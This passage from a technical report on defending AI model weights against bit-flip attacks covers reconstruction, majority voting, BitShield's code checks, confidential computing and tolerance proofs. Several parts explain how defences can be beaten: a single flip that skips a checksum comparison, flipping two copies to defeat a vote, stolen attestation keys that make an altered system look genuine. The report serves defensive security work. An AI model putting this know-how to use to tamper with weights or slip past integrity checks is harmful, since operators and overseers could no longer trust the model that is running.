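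Weight reconstruction, a 2020 method that Guo and colleagues summarise, limits the damage from a flip without detecting it. It averages each group of weights, rounds the average, and clips every weight to a narrow range around it. In a group of 64, a flip that moves one weight by 128 steps moves the average by only two, and coarse rounding often removes that shift. Clipping then moves the damaged weight back towards the average, but usually not to its original value, so the running weights still differ from the verified ones. A guarantee would require a proof that the reconstructed network tolerates the difference. An attacker who knew the groups could presumably flip several bits in one group to move its average further. Guo and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind weaken attacks but cannot prevent them.

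Storing three copies of a value and taking a majority vote can restore it exactly. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, does this for biases and other high-precision values, which the later bias attack also targets in quantised networks. Each time the program needs one of these values, it reads all three copies, uses the value that at least two share, and overwrites any copy that differs. In a simulation of a small device, this added 0.3% to the running time on average. The extra copies took up at most 8.2% of the model's size.

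Abumandour then simulated 32 random flips in these values across six networks. Accuracy fell by a tenth or more in 53% to 100% of runs without the vote, depending on the network, and in at most 0.7% of runs with it. An attacker can still defeat the vote by flipping the same bit in two copies, but storing five copies makes this harder. For ResNet-50, if each bit flipped with a probability of one in a thousand, five copies would lower the chance of a successful attack from about one in a thousand to one in a million.

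The scheme in the thesis does not protect the 8-bit weights against an attacker who knows their values. Extending the three-copy vote to a whole language model would triple its memory use and, on a server with few requests, roughly triple the time per token. The vote would also be less reliable than a good tag. GPUThor found about 13 weak cells per million bits on an RTX A6000. If weak cells are scattered at random at that rate, the chance that two of a bit's three copies are on weak cells is about 3 × 0.0000133², or one in 1.9 billion. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits, so about 34 of them would be exposed, or fewer after accounting for the direction of each flip.

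### Faults in the checker

An attacker may find it easier to disable a run-time check than to get altered weights past it. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) points out that when a compiler builds a network into a standalone program, it also builds in any such check, so bit flips can target the check too.

*BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flip changes a copy instruction into instructions that end the current routine. If a checksum comparison comes later in that routine, the processor never reaches it, so a 256-bit hash would be no better than a two-bit one. In 13 compiled image classifiers, flipping a single code bit could reduce accuracy to the level of guessing for an average of 2.9% of the bits.

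BitShield uses two checks to detect changes to the program's code. Before each layer, the program computes a checksum of its own code and deliberately crashes if the checksum is wrong. One bit flip could disable that comparison, so the second check uses the checksum without comparing it to anything. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers in this check with the correct checksum, and the program unscrambles them with the one it computes while running. If the code has changed, the numbers come out wrong and the check's result is likely to look abnormal.

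A program can check for an attack by testing the network's behaviour. It measures the difference between the network's output and a uniform guess, computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the last layer's weights, and adds up the gradient's absolute values. It reports an attack if the total falls well outside the range of totals for the training data.

BitShield was tested in 7,500 simulated attacks, which used published data on weak DRAM cells and assumed an attacker who knew the whole design. Only 2.5% of the attacks succeeded, although about a third failed because the attacker could not find suitable bits to flip. None of the attacks on the code succeeded, compared with 7.5% of the attacks on the weights. The success rate for attacks on the weights rose to 15.3% when the attacker avoided up to 90% of the weight bits to escape detection. BitShield added 2.5% to the running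 time on average, and 8.2% for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

These results are useful to an operator who wants to stop most attacks, but they do not show that the weights are unchanged. The behavioural test looks for unusual gradients, and some altered weights produce normal gradients. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if accuracy fell by 3% or more, so their experiments do not measure resistance to a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact. However, BitShield could protect the code that runs a full weight check. An attacker would then have to corrupt several parts of the program at once, but to conclude that the weights are unchanged, the operator would still have to assume that this had not happened.

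### What confidential computing adds

The key, the reference value and the checker need to be somewhere the attacker cannot reach. Confidential computing provides a trusted execution environment, where hardware protects a program even from the computer's operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run AI models this way, using isolation, attestation and encryption.

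Isolation prevents other software from reading or overwriting the program's memory, so it would stop an attacker who has taken over the operating system from directly replacing the weights. It stops Rowhammer only if the attacker cannot hammer nearby rows, for example because one customer has the whole GPU.

Attestation lets a customer confirm which program is running. The hardware signs a document containing hashes of the program, the operating system and the start-up software. This supports the premise that the code is correct, but the hashes cover the software only as it was at launch, so they do not reveal a later bit flip. The usual design also loads the weights separately, so the attested program must check them itself.

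Encryption hides the contents of memory but does not necessarily reveal changes. Many memory encryption schemes work on 16-byte blocks, and flipping one encrypted bit turns the whole block into random data when the processor decrypts it. The attacker can no longer choose which bit of a weight changes, but a block holds eight 16-bit floating-point weights, and the chance that at least one of them has a 1 in its top exponent bit after decryption is 1 − 2^−8, or 99.6%. A flip that would have caused only a harmless rounding error without encryption could therefore ruin the model.

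Integrity protection adds a keyed tag to each block, which the hardware checks at every read. For data that change often, it must also prevent an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old tag. Weights are simpler to protect because they don't change while the model is loaded.

For GPUs with built-in confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's H100, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the weights arrive encrypted and the GPU decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory. Encryption protects the weights on the way to the GPU. Once there, they are protected mainly by access control and ECC, which can miscorrect three flips in a word. The design has no keyed tag that the GPU checks whenever it reads a weight.

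This reflects the technology's purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define its threat model as attacks on the integrity of code and the confidentiality of data. Weights count as data, so the model covers their confidentiality but not their integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a similar imbalance across AI security, where keeping weights secret receives more attention than preventing tampering.

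Physical access weakens the protections that confidential computing provides. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small circuit between a server's processor and its memory modules. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that processors use to sign attestation documents. A dishonest operator with such a key could make an altered system appear genuine. A customer who relies on attestation therefore has to trust whoever has physical access to the server.

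### Integrity checks compared with tolerance proofs

| | Integrity check | Tolerance proof |
|---|---|---|
| Flips covered | any number, with a 2^−n chance of a miss for an ideal n-bit tag | only those within the stated limit |
| Size of model | any size, at a cost that grows with the number of bytes | about 130,000 parameters in the largest full test |
| Fragile networks | suitable | impossible if an allowed flip breaks the specification |
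| Main cost | time and memory while the model runs | computation before deployment |
| Flip between check and use | escapes that check | covered if within the limit |
| Fault on the read path | covered only if the checker uses the fetched copy | covered only if it has the same effect as an allowed change to the stored weights |
| Fault in code or cached results | needs separate checks | not covered |
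| What the operator must trust | the key, the reference value and the checker | the limit on flips |
| When flips occur | the service stops to reload the weights | the service continues, with no warning if flips exceed the limit |

An attacker who cannot change an answer unnoticed may still be able to use random flips to make the network stop and reload its weights constantly. A network proven to tolerate certain flips could keep running through them.

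The two methods also work well together, because frequent checks limit how many flips can build up. Suppose flips arrived at random about once per second, as on the most vulnerable card in the *GPUThor* tests, and a check ran every 10 ms. The chance that the first interval with a flip also contained a second one would be about 0.5%, so a proof for single flips would cover most intervals. The real chance could be higher, because hammering one page can flip several weak cells at almost the same time. For now, this combination is practical only for networks small enough for BFAVerifier. These networks are also the fastest to check, since reading 130,000 8-bit parameters takes well under a millisecond.
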